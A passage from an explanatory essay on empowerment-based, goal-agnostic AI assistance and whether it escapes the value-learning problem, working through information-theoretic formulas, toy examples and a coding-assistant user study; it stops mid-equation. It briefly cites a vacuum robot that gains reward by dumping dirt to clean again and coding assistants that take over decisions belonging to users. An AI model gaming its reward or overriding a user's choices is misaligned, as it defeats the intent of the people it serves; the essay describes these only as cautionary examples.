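# Whether goal-agnostic assistance escapes or relocates the value-learning problem

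## What is goal-agnostic assistance, and which problem is it meant to avoid?

Goal-agnostic assistance is a way of designing machines to help a person without estimating what that person wants. The machine tries to increase what the person can bring about, whatever their goal is. Most versions measure this with empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can determine the future state of the world, in bits. The approach comes from robotics and information theory and is now also part of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. The main alternative there is goal inference, which means estimating a person's goal from their behaviour and then helping with that goal.

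### The value-learning problem

Both approaches respond to the value-learning problem, which is the difficulty of getting a machine to act on what people value when nobody can write those values down correctly and behaviour reveals them only partly. According to the abstract of Nate Soares's technical report "The value learning problem", in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), even a superintelligent machine acts as programmed, and the formal specification in its program may fit human intentions badly.

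Hand-written objectives go wrong in familiar ways. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and a textbook case of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up.

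The obvious remedy is to let the machine learn the objective from what people do. The second half of the problem is that people care about many things their actions never show. Someone can care about a forest on another continent without ever doing anything that a household robot could read as evidence of it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem, in which the machine has to predict the rest of a person's values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx thinks it can be solved because human values have a rational structure, so some of them give evidence about others.

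### The assistance game

The standard answer to the value-learning problem is the assistance game. In this game, a state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the person or the robot can do in that state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, with higher numbers for better results.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, takes a record of someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it directly for assistance. A robot that adopts a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. The technique also assumes that people act efficiently, as if nobody were watching, which rules out teaching, such as pausing while making coffee to show the robot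 where the spare coffee is.

Their assistance game fixes both problems. At the start, a parameter $\theta$, which determines the reward function, is drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know. This distribution is the prior over goals, meaning the probabilities assigned to possible goals before anyone has learned anything about the particular person. Only the person sees $\theta$. At each step, the person and the robot observe the state $s$, act, and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and robot's actions. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn $\theta$ and the person has a reason to reveal it.

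In an example from the same paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If the person is almost indifferent, with $\theta = 0.51$, and acts as if alone, they make two paperclips, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot, which started with every value of $\theta$ equally likely, learns only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, so it uses the average of 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 45.9 to the person, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. If both players had understood "one of each" as a signal of near-indifference, the person would have given up 0.02 in the first round and gained 4.1 in the next.

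Researchers still build on the framework. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the two players repeat many times. The algorithms are guaranteed to approach a fraction $1-1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

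In an assistance game, the robot is uncertain which utility function (a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes) the person has. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that the framework still assumes the person has one. This assumption is open to objection because people who are unsure what they want, or who change their minds, fit the model poorly.

### How a wrong guess becomes wrong help

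The robot's belief about the goal changes by Bayes' rule. After it sees the person take action $a$ in state $s$, it sets

$$P(\theta \mid a, s) \;\propto\; P(a \mid s, \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

The designer supplies both factors on the right, and either can be wrong. A mismatch between a system's assumptions and the truth is called misspecification.

The factor $P(\theta)$ contains the list of possible goals. A goal missing from the list has probability zero, and no amount of observation can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Suppose a kitchen robot considers only tea and coffee, but the person is boiling water for a hot-water bottle. Every action the person takes will push the robot toward one drink or the other, and it may become very confident.

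The factor $P(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the human model, which describes how people with a given goal behave. The usual choice is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Real people depart from this model systematically, for instance by discounting the future too steeply or misjudging how a device works. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot arm may push it the wrong way, and a robot that treats the push as a sensible choice will infer a goal on the wrong side of the table. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that all the common models are far simpler than the true relation between preference and behaviour, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) dismisses a human model with no misspecification as unrealistic.

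How much does a slightly wrong human model matter? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there could be a person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the assumed model in every state, and whose reward the robot would still get badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half of the largest squared error possible. The construction is contrived, though, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the robot happened to observe. Under a smoothness condition on how behaviour varies with the reward (strong log-concavity, with a constant $c$), they obtained a reassuring bound:

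$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi\big) \right].$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. The right side is the average gap between the person's real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, in a standard measure of difference between probability distributions. Making the human model accurate enough to halve this gap also halves the bound. Experiments with simulated biases and with real people's demonstrations agreed with the hopeful result, but a simple navigation problem violates the smoothness condition.

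So human irrationality is a weaker argument against goal inference than it sounds, at least when the true goal is on the helper's list of candidate goals. If the goal isn't on the list, a better model of human behavior won't help the helper infer it. *MindZero* (2026) describes another difficulty, timing, in a block-building task. There is little left to help with if the helper infers the goal late, but a helper that infers it too early can go after the wrong blocks and be set back considerably when it has to change course.

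### Empowerment

Goal-agnostic assistance drops the belief about $\theta$, so it needs some other quantity to increase. The usual choice is empowerment, which *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed as a single, general-purpose measure of how well placed an organism is. The measure was not designed for assistance. Their companion paper, *Empowerment*, starts from the examples of a bacterium in sugar, a chimpanzee with high status and a person with money in the bank, all of which have more options for what to do next. The advice that follows from the measure is "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

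The definition rests on mutual information, which says how much one learns about one thing by observing another. Start with entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome before one sees it: $H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and eight equally likely outcomes have 3. The mutual information between an agent's actions $A$ and the later state $S$ is the uncertainty about the state minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the actions:

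$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

If the actions determine the outcome, the last term is zero. If the outcome does not depend on the actions, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. For example, if a person can pull either of two levers but both trigger the same coin toss, two outcomes are possible and the person has no control over which one occurs.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Klyubin and colleagues removed that dependence by taking the best case. Empowerment over $n$ steps is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the $n$ actions could produce:

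$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n).$$

Engineers call such a maximum a channel capacity, the term for the most information a noisy telephone line can carry. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions through the world to what the agent later perceives. The original version fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes Philippe Capdepuy's later extension to agents that respond to what they see along the way.

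In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one result, the formula becomes a matter of counting. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the derivation. Knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the state, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and only $H(S)$ remains to maximise. Entropy is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, and the agent can arrange that by spreading its choices evenly over those states. With $N$ distinguishable reachable states, each has probability $1/N$, and

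$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 N.$$

Suppose a person in a locked room can end the next minute either on the bed or in the chair. Those 2 states give $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If a helper unlocks the door and the person can also reach six places outside, there are 8 states, or $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so the helper has added 2 bits. The helper doesn't need to know whether the person meant to go out, and the gain is the same if the person stays in the chair. A second way of reaching the chair would add nothing, because the measure counts each reachable state once, however many routes lead to it.

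Klyubin and colleagues worked out a larger example, in which an agent on an endless square grid can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. In $n$ steps it can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells. Its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is 2.32 bits for one step and 5.93 bits for five. Counting reachable cells doesn't generally work in noisy worlds, where empowerment can be computed with a standard iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

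An agent that seeks empowerment seeks places where it has many options, but it need not use them. It may stand at the edge of a cliff because it could jump from there, as long as its footing is secure, and never jump. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own empowerment will not go to a goal that lies in a place with few options.

### From the agent's own options to someone else's

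In this early work the agent raised its own empowerment. Later researchers kept the formula but changed whose actions go into it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls an agent egoistic if it maximises its own empowerment and altruistic if it maximises another agent's.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe a robot that moves so as to increase a person's empowerment, the channel capacity from the person's actions to what the person later perceives. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks the person's way but cannot harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the person past, and low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. The robot was not programmed with any concept of lasers or personal space. Salge and Polani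 offer this as a rule of thumb to accompany a robot's main task, and say that it is not a complete account of ethical behaviour.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), proposed the idea as a direct alternative to goal inference and tested it with real users. Their example is a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals watches the person, wrongly concludes that they want door B, and opens B. A robot that tries to increase the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person cannot fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

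The calculation is the same as for the locked room, with the person's current position counted as one state. With all doors shut, the person has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. Opening B gives 1 bit, and opening both B and C gives $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The total stays at 1.58 bits if A and D are opened as well. The person reaches C although the robot never estimated how much they value it.

The picture is an illustration, not an experiment, and it favors the empowerment method because opening an unneeded door has no downside. Even so, the robot must already have a fact about the person's body to leave A shut, and a rule that counts two doorways into the same room as one outcome to leave D shut. Someone who prefers to enter by D, perhaps because C opens onto a staircase, would want a different rule.

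Later versions changed the measure but still did not infer goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares the helper to a good parent, who equips a child to make choices without prescribing the outcome, and computes empowerment from how the person actually behaves. Heitzig and Potham (2026) use the strongest wording in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, where they explore a "completely goal-agnostic approach" in which the robot neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals. Their robot does, however, have a set of possible goals and a model of how people would act if they had each one. It uses these to estimate, in effect, how many goals each person could attain.

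### Three things that "avoiding values" could mean

A claim that such a helper does without human values can be any of three claims, of very different strength.

1. The helper does not infer this person's goal. It has no belief about $\theta$ that changes as it watches the person.
2. The helper does not weight outcomes. Reaching the kitchen counts for exactly as much as reaching the broom cupboard.
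3. The design contains no normative choice, meaning no decision that rests on a view about what is good for people or whose interests matter.

A helper that infers nothing about anyone's goal can still rely on value judgments. Suppose a designer decides, before meeting any user, that access to food counts ten times as much as access to the roof. The helper then infers no goals, but it weights some outcomes far more than others. Even if the weights are removed and the helper treats all outcomes alike, someone has still decided that it should serve the resident of the house and not count the neighbours.

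Du and colleagues' statement that their agents learn to help "without any information or prior assumptions about the human's goals or intentions" supports the first claim and perhaps the second, but not the third. Heitzig and Potham's approach is goal-agnostic in the first sense but openly normative in its design, so they would not want to make the third claim. They start from a duty to empower others, above all those with little power, and deliberately build an aversion to inequality into the mathematics.

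A designer who wants to move the robot from the drawing of four doors into an actual building has to settle at least the following:

- the human model: which actions the helper supposes the person can take, or will take;
- the state representation: which features have to differ before two outcomes count as two;
- the horizon: how many steps ahead the helper looks, or how steeply it discounts later ones;
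- the weights: whether all outcomes, or all possible goals, count equally;
- the people: whose empowerment counts, and how to trade one person's against another's or a bystander's;
- the balance with other aims: in the formula of Du and colleagues, a coefficient that sets empowerment against the rest of the robot's reward, such as avoiding collisions.

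## Should the helper count what a person could do or what they actually do?

Empowerment links a person's actions to later states, so a helper cannot compute it without assigning a probability to each action the person might take. To get those probabilities, researchers have assumed that the person chooses in the best possible way, at random, as they actually do, or in a different way for each goal they might have. Each of these assumptions is a model of the human, even when researchers present their method as doing without one.

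### Four models of the person

Channel capacity, the original definition, is the largest mutual information $I(A;S')$ between the actions $A$ and the later state $S'$ that any way of choosing the actions could produce. Du and colleagues call the way of choosing a probing distribution because it is used only to compute the number, not to generate behaviour. The person need not act that way or even be able to.

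The experiments in the same paper replace the maximum with random action. In a small grid where heavy blocks hem in a simulated person, the helper sampled 1,000 trajectories from the current state and took the logarithm of the number of different end states:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{E}}(s) = \log \big|\{ s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(1000)} \}\big|.$$

The tests with real users used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing site. Position is continuous, so two trajectories almost never end in exactly the same place, and counting end states is useless. The helper instead ran 10 random trajectories and used the variance of the lander's final positions. This shortcut assumes that random disturbances are small and equal everywhere. If they aren't, the variance can be misleading. For example, gusts of wind would scatter the lander and raise the variance while leaving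 the player with less control.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the person's own behaviour. Its measure, effective empowerment, adds up the mutual information between each of the person's actions and a later state, with the person following their actual policy $\pi_H$ and the helper following $\pi_R$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

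The later state $s^+$ lies a random number of steps ahead, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead it tends to be. Part of the reason for this choice is practical. A helper can collect samples of what people do, but it has no samples of what a more capable person would have done in their place. The paper's algorithm, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), trains two predictors of the future, one that sees the person's current action and one that doesn't. The helper's reward is in effect

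$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)},$$

which is zero if knowing the action does nothing for the prediction. The paper describes this as working "without assuming a human model". It is true that the designer writes down no formula for human behaviour. The record of the person's behaviour is then the model, and the helper has to be able to observe the person's actions, a requirement that the paper lists among its main limitations.

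Heitzig and Potham use a separate policy for every possible goal $g$, where a goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. Goal-attainment capability, $C^g(s)$, is the discounted probability that the person gets from state $s$ to goal $g$:

$$C^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and not in } g,\\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

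The average runs over the next state $s'$, given the person's policy for $g$, the helper's policy and everyone else's behaviour. The person's individual power, in bits, combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$, which must exceed 1, sets how much more a reliable goal counts than an unreliable one. With $\zeta = 2$, two goals that the person is certain to reach give $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time give $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits. Heitzig and Potham arrive at 2 by a symmetry argument. A person who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes at will has $\log_2 k$ bits. If one of the $k$ outcomes happens at random whatever the person does, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which they interpret as nature holding all the power. The two values are equal and opposite only when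 $\zeta = 2$.

### A choice of drinks machine

Suppose a helper has to pick a drinks machine for someone's office. One machine sells mint tea, coffee, soup and hot chocolate, and the person would press "mint tea" every time. The other sells only coffee and hot chocolate, and the person would press each button half the time, having no strong preference between them. Each button reliably delivers its drink. Without discounting and with $\zeta = 2$, the measures are as follows.

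| Human model | Four drinks, always mint tea | Two drinks, half and half |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice (capacity) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Random presses | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Actual presses (effective empowerment) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Goal-conditioned, if presses follow wishes | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Goal-conditioned, if presses ignore wishes | 0 bits | −1 bit |

A helper that maximises capacity installs the machine with four drinks, while one that maximises effective empowerment installs the machine that doesn't sell mint tea. When each action has a definite result, effective empowerment equals the uncertainty about what will happen next, so a person who always has the same drink scores zero and someone who presses buttons at random gets the highest score.

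The same calculation applies to more serious help. Suppose a wheelchair user would always go out of the front door, but a step prevents it. Before the helper builds a ramp, the person's action makes no difference to where they end up. Afterwards they leave every time, so their action is still perfectly predictable and the mutual information at the door is still zero. The helper gets credit for the ramp only if the person goes on to do varied things outside.

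That last clause is a valid defence, because ESR adds up mutual information over the whole future. A theorem in the same paper also ties effective empowerment to reward, but to reward averaged over a broad range of possible goals, which one person with a fixed taste does not represent. The measure also depends on what the helper can see. If the person strictly alternates between coffee and hot chocolate and the helper remembers yesterday's drink, today's press is predictable, so the two-drink machine also drops to 0 bits.

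### Average distance and largest distance

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a geometric picture of mutual information that would answer the drinks-machine objection if it held for effective empowerment. Each action leads to its own probability distribution over future states. Averaging these distributions, weighted by how often the person takes each action, gives $\bar p$. According to a remark in the paper, mutual information equals the distance from $\bar p$ to the furthest distribution the person could achieve, measured by the standard divergence between probability distributions. If so, a person scores highly whenever some action open to them could lead to a distribution far from $\bar p$, even if they never take that action.

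Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, supply the mathematics behind the picture, and their formula has an average where the remark has a maximum:

$$I(A;S') = \sum_a \pi(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid a)\,\Vert\,\bar p\big).$$

An average equals its largest term only if every term with nonzero weight is equally large. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this holds when $\pi$ is the choice of actions that maximises mutual information. All the actions it uses lie at the same distance from $\bar p$, and no unused action lies further away. So the remark is correct for channel capacity, but not in general for other quantities.

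Suppose the person at the smaller machine presses "coffee" 90 per cent of the time and "hot chocolate" 10 per cent. The divergence is $\log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.15$ bits for coffee and $\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 3.32$ bits for hot chocolate. The true mutual information is the average of these, weighted by how often the person presses each button, which is 0.47 bits. The remark's formula gives 3.32. If the person presses each button equally often, both divergences are 1 bit and the formulas agree. For the person who only ever has mint tea, the mutual information is 0 and the remark's formula gives infinity, because coffee has probability zero under $\bar p$.

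The slip does not harm ESR as an algorithm, because ESR's reward averages over actions the person actually takes. But a high score does not necessarily mean the person can reach a wide range of futures.

### Options that nobody can find

Capacity, by contrast, can overstate what a person is able to do. If a store cupboard has a four-digit lock, one of the 10,000 codes opens it, so capacity counts the open cupboard as a reachable state even for someone who has forgotten the code. A helper that tries 1,000 random codes would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding the right one, so the random model usually leaves out the open cupboard, even for someone who knows the code.

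The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which argues that AI should aim to empower people, points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive calculation of what a person could do therefore treats the money as already available, although nobody could compute the keystrokes. The essay suggests counting only states that the person is likely to be able to reach, and says practical approximations should ease the problem somewhat. That is sensible, but the helper must then judge what the person can work out, remember and physically do, and measuring capacity had seemed to make such judgments unnecessary.

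Capacity can also leave out useful options. Suppose a town has three buses that make unpredictable diversions. The first goes to the market 70 per cent of the time and to the library 30 per cent. The second goes to the station 70 per cent of the time and to the library 30 per cent. The third goes to the library 40 per cent of the time, and to the market and the station 30 per cent each. The third bus is therefore the best choice for anyone who wants the library. But the capacity is 0.7 bits, which is achieved by taking the first and second buses equally often and never the third, so a helper could cancel the third bus without lowering anybody's capacity.

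This holds beyond the particular numbers used here. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, outside special cases, maximising mutual information uses no more policies than there are states, while the number of policies that are best for some goal can be exponentially larger. By contrast, losing the third bus lowers Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power from 0.19 to 0.10 bits, with $\zeta = 2$ and a passenger who always picks the best bus for their goal.

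### How long should the menu be?

The clearest practical difference between capacity and the goal-conditioned measure concerns the number of options. Heitzig and Potham consider a helper that chooses how many items, $k$, to put in front of someone. Each item leads to a different outcome, and the person wants exactly one of them. The person is Boltzmann-rational, and a higher value of the parameter $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If the wanted item is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the chance of picking it is

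$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

Every new item adds a goal to the sum and makes all the other goals a little harder to reach. Putting the probability into the formula for $I$ gives

$$I = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1},$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives the best menu size:

$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

For $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the answer is about 19. Capacity has no such peak, so a helper that maximised it would offer as many items as possible.

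| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the wanted one | Individual power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 bits | 9.97 bits |

In the middle row ($\beta = 3$), the menu that the formula rates best gives the person the wrong thing nearly half the time. With $\zeta = 2$, the best menu for anyone reasonably competent gives them about an even chance of getting what they want, because more competent people get longer menus. A designer who wanted that chance to be 95 per cent would need $\zeta$ to be around 10, and the menu in the middle row would shrink to two items. The symmetry argument for $\zeta = 2$ doesn't depend on how much people mind mistakes, and Heitzig and Potham themselves list $\zeta$ among the normative parameters of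 their design.

The result is also very sensitive to $\beta$, which enters through an exponential. If the helper assumes $\beta$ is 3 when it is actually 2, it offers 19 items instead of about 6, and the person finds the wanted one only 29 per cent of the time. The model also treats every wrong item as equally likely to be chosen, so it ignores sensible grouping, which makes long menus manageable in practice.

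Accounting for a person's mistakes also gives the helper a reason to ask for confirmation. In a second example from Heitzig and Potham, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99. The helper does best to ask once before it acts. A capacity maximiser would have no reason to ask, because it assumes the person makes no mistakes.

### Habit or preference?

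Calculating the goal-conditioned measure requires knowing what a person would do for each goal, and their behaviour alone may not reveal this. In the drinks-machine table, someone who always presses "mint tea" could have either 2 bits of power or 0. They have 2 bits if they press the button for whatever they want and always want mint tea. They have 0 bits if they press the top-left button out of habit and would do so even when they wanted soup.

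Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of ambiguity is completely general. They call the function that turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner, and it includes all the person's rationality, biases and blunders. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore its input and always produce that behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so further observation doesn't help.

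Simplicity alone does not single out the right explanation of a person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both a planner (how the person chooses actions) and a reward (what they want), and they find that absurd explanations are among the shortest. The person may want nothing and act as they do regardless, be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they do, or be perfectly irrational and hate everything they do. If a sensible explanation exists, reversing both the planner and the reward gives another of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite. These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on qualitative argument, that the explanation people would endorse is longer than the absurd ones.

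Their solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that can't be derived from observation alone. The argument does not apply to capacity and effective empowerment, because these measures need no planner and don't depend on whether an action was a mistake. Heitzig and Potham do consider whether an action was a mistake, and their human model, which has a policy for every goal, is effectively a planner.

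Heitzig and Potham reply that the helper doesn't infer anyone's actual goals, so it needs only a model of the world and of human behaviour, trained mostly on statistical data about human goals. This removes half of the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer must find both a reward and a planner, while the helper needs only the planner and runs it on every goal in turn.

Data on a million people pressing "mint tea" are as ambiguous as data on one person, because both record only behaviour. Population data help when the goals are known, as when an experimenter asks volunteers to fetch a particular object and records how often they succeed. The planner is then directly observable for those goals, provided that the volunteers really adopt them. Assuming that they do is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a mild one that few people would dispute.

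Population averages can also misdescribe individuals. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay. In one experiment the number was the last digits of each person's social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They ask whether anyone could measure such a bias for one person instead of a sample. A helper has the same difficulty with someone whose memory or dexterity is far from average, so a population model would offer that person a menu designed for people with average abilities.

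Heitzig and Potham suggest that a usable human model might have people follow a default habit with some probability and otherwise make a Boltzmann-rational choice, with a $\beta$ that may vary from state to state. People's habits and their beliefs about others would reflect social norms. Heitzig and Potham also warn that errors in the human model could lead to "wishful thinking". There is an incentive for such errors, because raising the assumed $\beta$ raises everybody's computed power without helping anyone.

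### Finishing the predictable part

The policy-based measure has produced the approach's most practical application so far, a coding assistant. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) observe that coding assistants built on large language models often begin helpfully but then go on to make decisions that belong to the user. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part of the code and then stop. Effective empowerment gives no credit for predictable actions, and Empower has the assistant take those actions itself so that the person reaches the next real choice sooner.

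The training works as follows. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model then estimates how probable the actual continuation is, given the text before the cut. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold,

$$i^* = \max\big\{\, i : -\log \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\big\},$$

where tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and $\hat\pi$ is the model's probability. The assistant learns to produce exactly those $i^*$ tokens.

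An inequality links entropy to empowerment. The mutual information between what the person types next and the later text can't exceed the entropy of what they type next. If that entropy is low, typing the text gives the person little influence over the result, and Ellis and colleagues conclude that the assistant may as well type it. But high entropy doesn't imply much influence. The name of a temporary variable can be hard to predict and still hardly matter, so Empower may stop where nothing important is at stake.

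The method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* assumes that the person would accept whatever the original writer wrote, that a language model's probabilities approximate the person's own, and that a single sample is enough to estimate the entropy. In place of human text, the experiments used attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming problems by another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, without filtering out the failures. An assistant trained this way learns predictable mistakes along with predictable code. The paper's lay summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes text that the assistant "is confident every human would write". The threshold in the user study, $\eta = 4$, falls some way short of that, since it admits continuations with a joint probability of just over 6 per cent, or about 80 per cent per token for a string of a dozen tokens.

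The study had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in an order hidden from participants and researchers. One assistant was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with Empower. The other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants (78 per cent) said they would rather use Empower ($p = 0.015$). That $p$-value corresponds to a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.031. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's, a relative difference of 31 per cent. They also deleted less of the text they accepted from Empower, 9.6 characters per suggestion against 12.9. Sixty-one per cent found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but a difference that size could easily be chance ($p =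 0.24$).

People seem to have liked that Empower made fewer and shorter suggestions. It made about 208 per participant, compared with about 333 from the untrained model, and they were roughly half as long. Based on the averages, each participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. People might have liked an assistant that made fewer, shorter suggestions whatever principle it was based on, and the study did not include another such assistant for comparison.

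Simulated tests partly fill the gap. When Gemma-3-27B-it played the programmer, assistants limited to 10 tokens came close to Empower's acceptance rate for two of the three models tested, but the simulated programmer solved more problems with Empower. Empower had been trained on programs written by Gemma, the same model it was helping in this test. It still led on problems solved when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, played the programmer.

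Ellis and colleagues used no human feedback in training, but they did use human preferences to set the threshold at which the assistant stops and leaves the decision to the user. They chose its value for the user study after a pilot in which participants tended to prefer the assistant with $\eta = 4$.

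## Who decides which outcomes count as different?

Even after a designer has chosen a human model, the empowerment score depends on the state representation, which is the list of features the helper uses to distinguish outcomes. In a deterministic world, the score depends on how many states the person can reach, so adding a feature to the list can change which of two plans the helper picks.

### The garden and the library

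Suppose a helper can wheel someone into either a garden or a library. A grid divides the garden into 16 cells and the library into 4, and the person can reach every cell of whichever place they are in. If the state records only the person's position, the garden gives $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits and the library gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the helper picks the garden.

Now let the state also record which of the library's 8 books the person is holding. The person always holds one in the library, and the garden has no books. The library then has $4 \times 8 = 32$ states, or 5 bits, while the garden stays at 4 bits. The helper now picks the library, although nothing about the person or the two places has changed. If the designer also recorded which of 4 flowers the person had picked in the garden, the garden would have 64 states, or 6 bits, and the helper would pick it again.

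Features that both places offer equally don't affect the ranking. For example, recording which of 4 directions the person faces multiplies both counts by 4, which adds 2 bits to each score. The ranking depends on features that only one place offers, and those are usually people's reasons for choosing one place over the other.

Tools need less attention from the designer. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent in a small grid where a key gives access to cells that are otherwise closed. The agent, which sought states of high empowerment, fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room. A designer who recorded only position would still get a helper that hands out keys, because a key makes more positions reachable. The same helper would have no such reason to hand out a novel. A short list of features can therefore cover things useful for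 getting somewhere, but it leaves out things people enjoy for their own sake unless someone adds them.

### What a choice of features can change

Let $f$ be a rule that turns each detailed state into a new description. If $f$ is one-to-one it merely renames the states, and the mutual information between actions and outcomes stays the same. It makes no difference whether the designer names the cells or numbers them. If $f$ merges some states, for instance by forgetting which book is in hand, the data-processing inequality applies:

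$$I(A; f(S)) \le I(A; S).$$

Blurring the description of an outcome cannot add information about the action that led to it. The inequality holds for every way of choosing actions, so it also holds for the best way, which defines empowerment. For any given way of choosing actions, the exact loss is

$$I(A;S) - I(A;f(S)) = I(A; S \mid f(S)),$$

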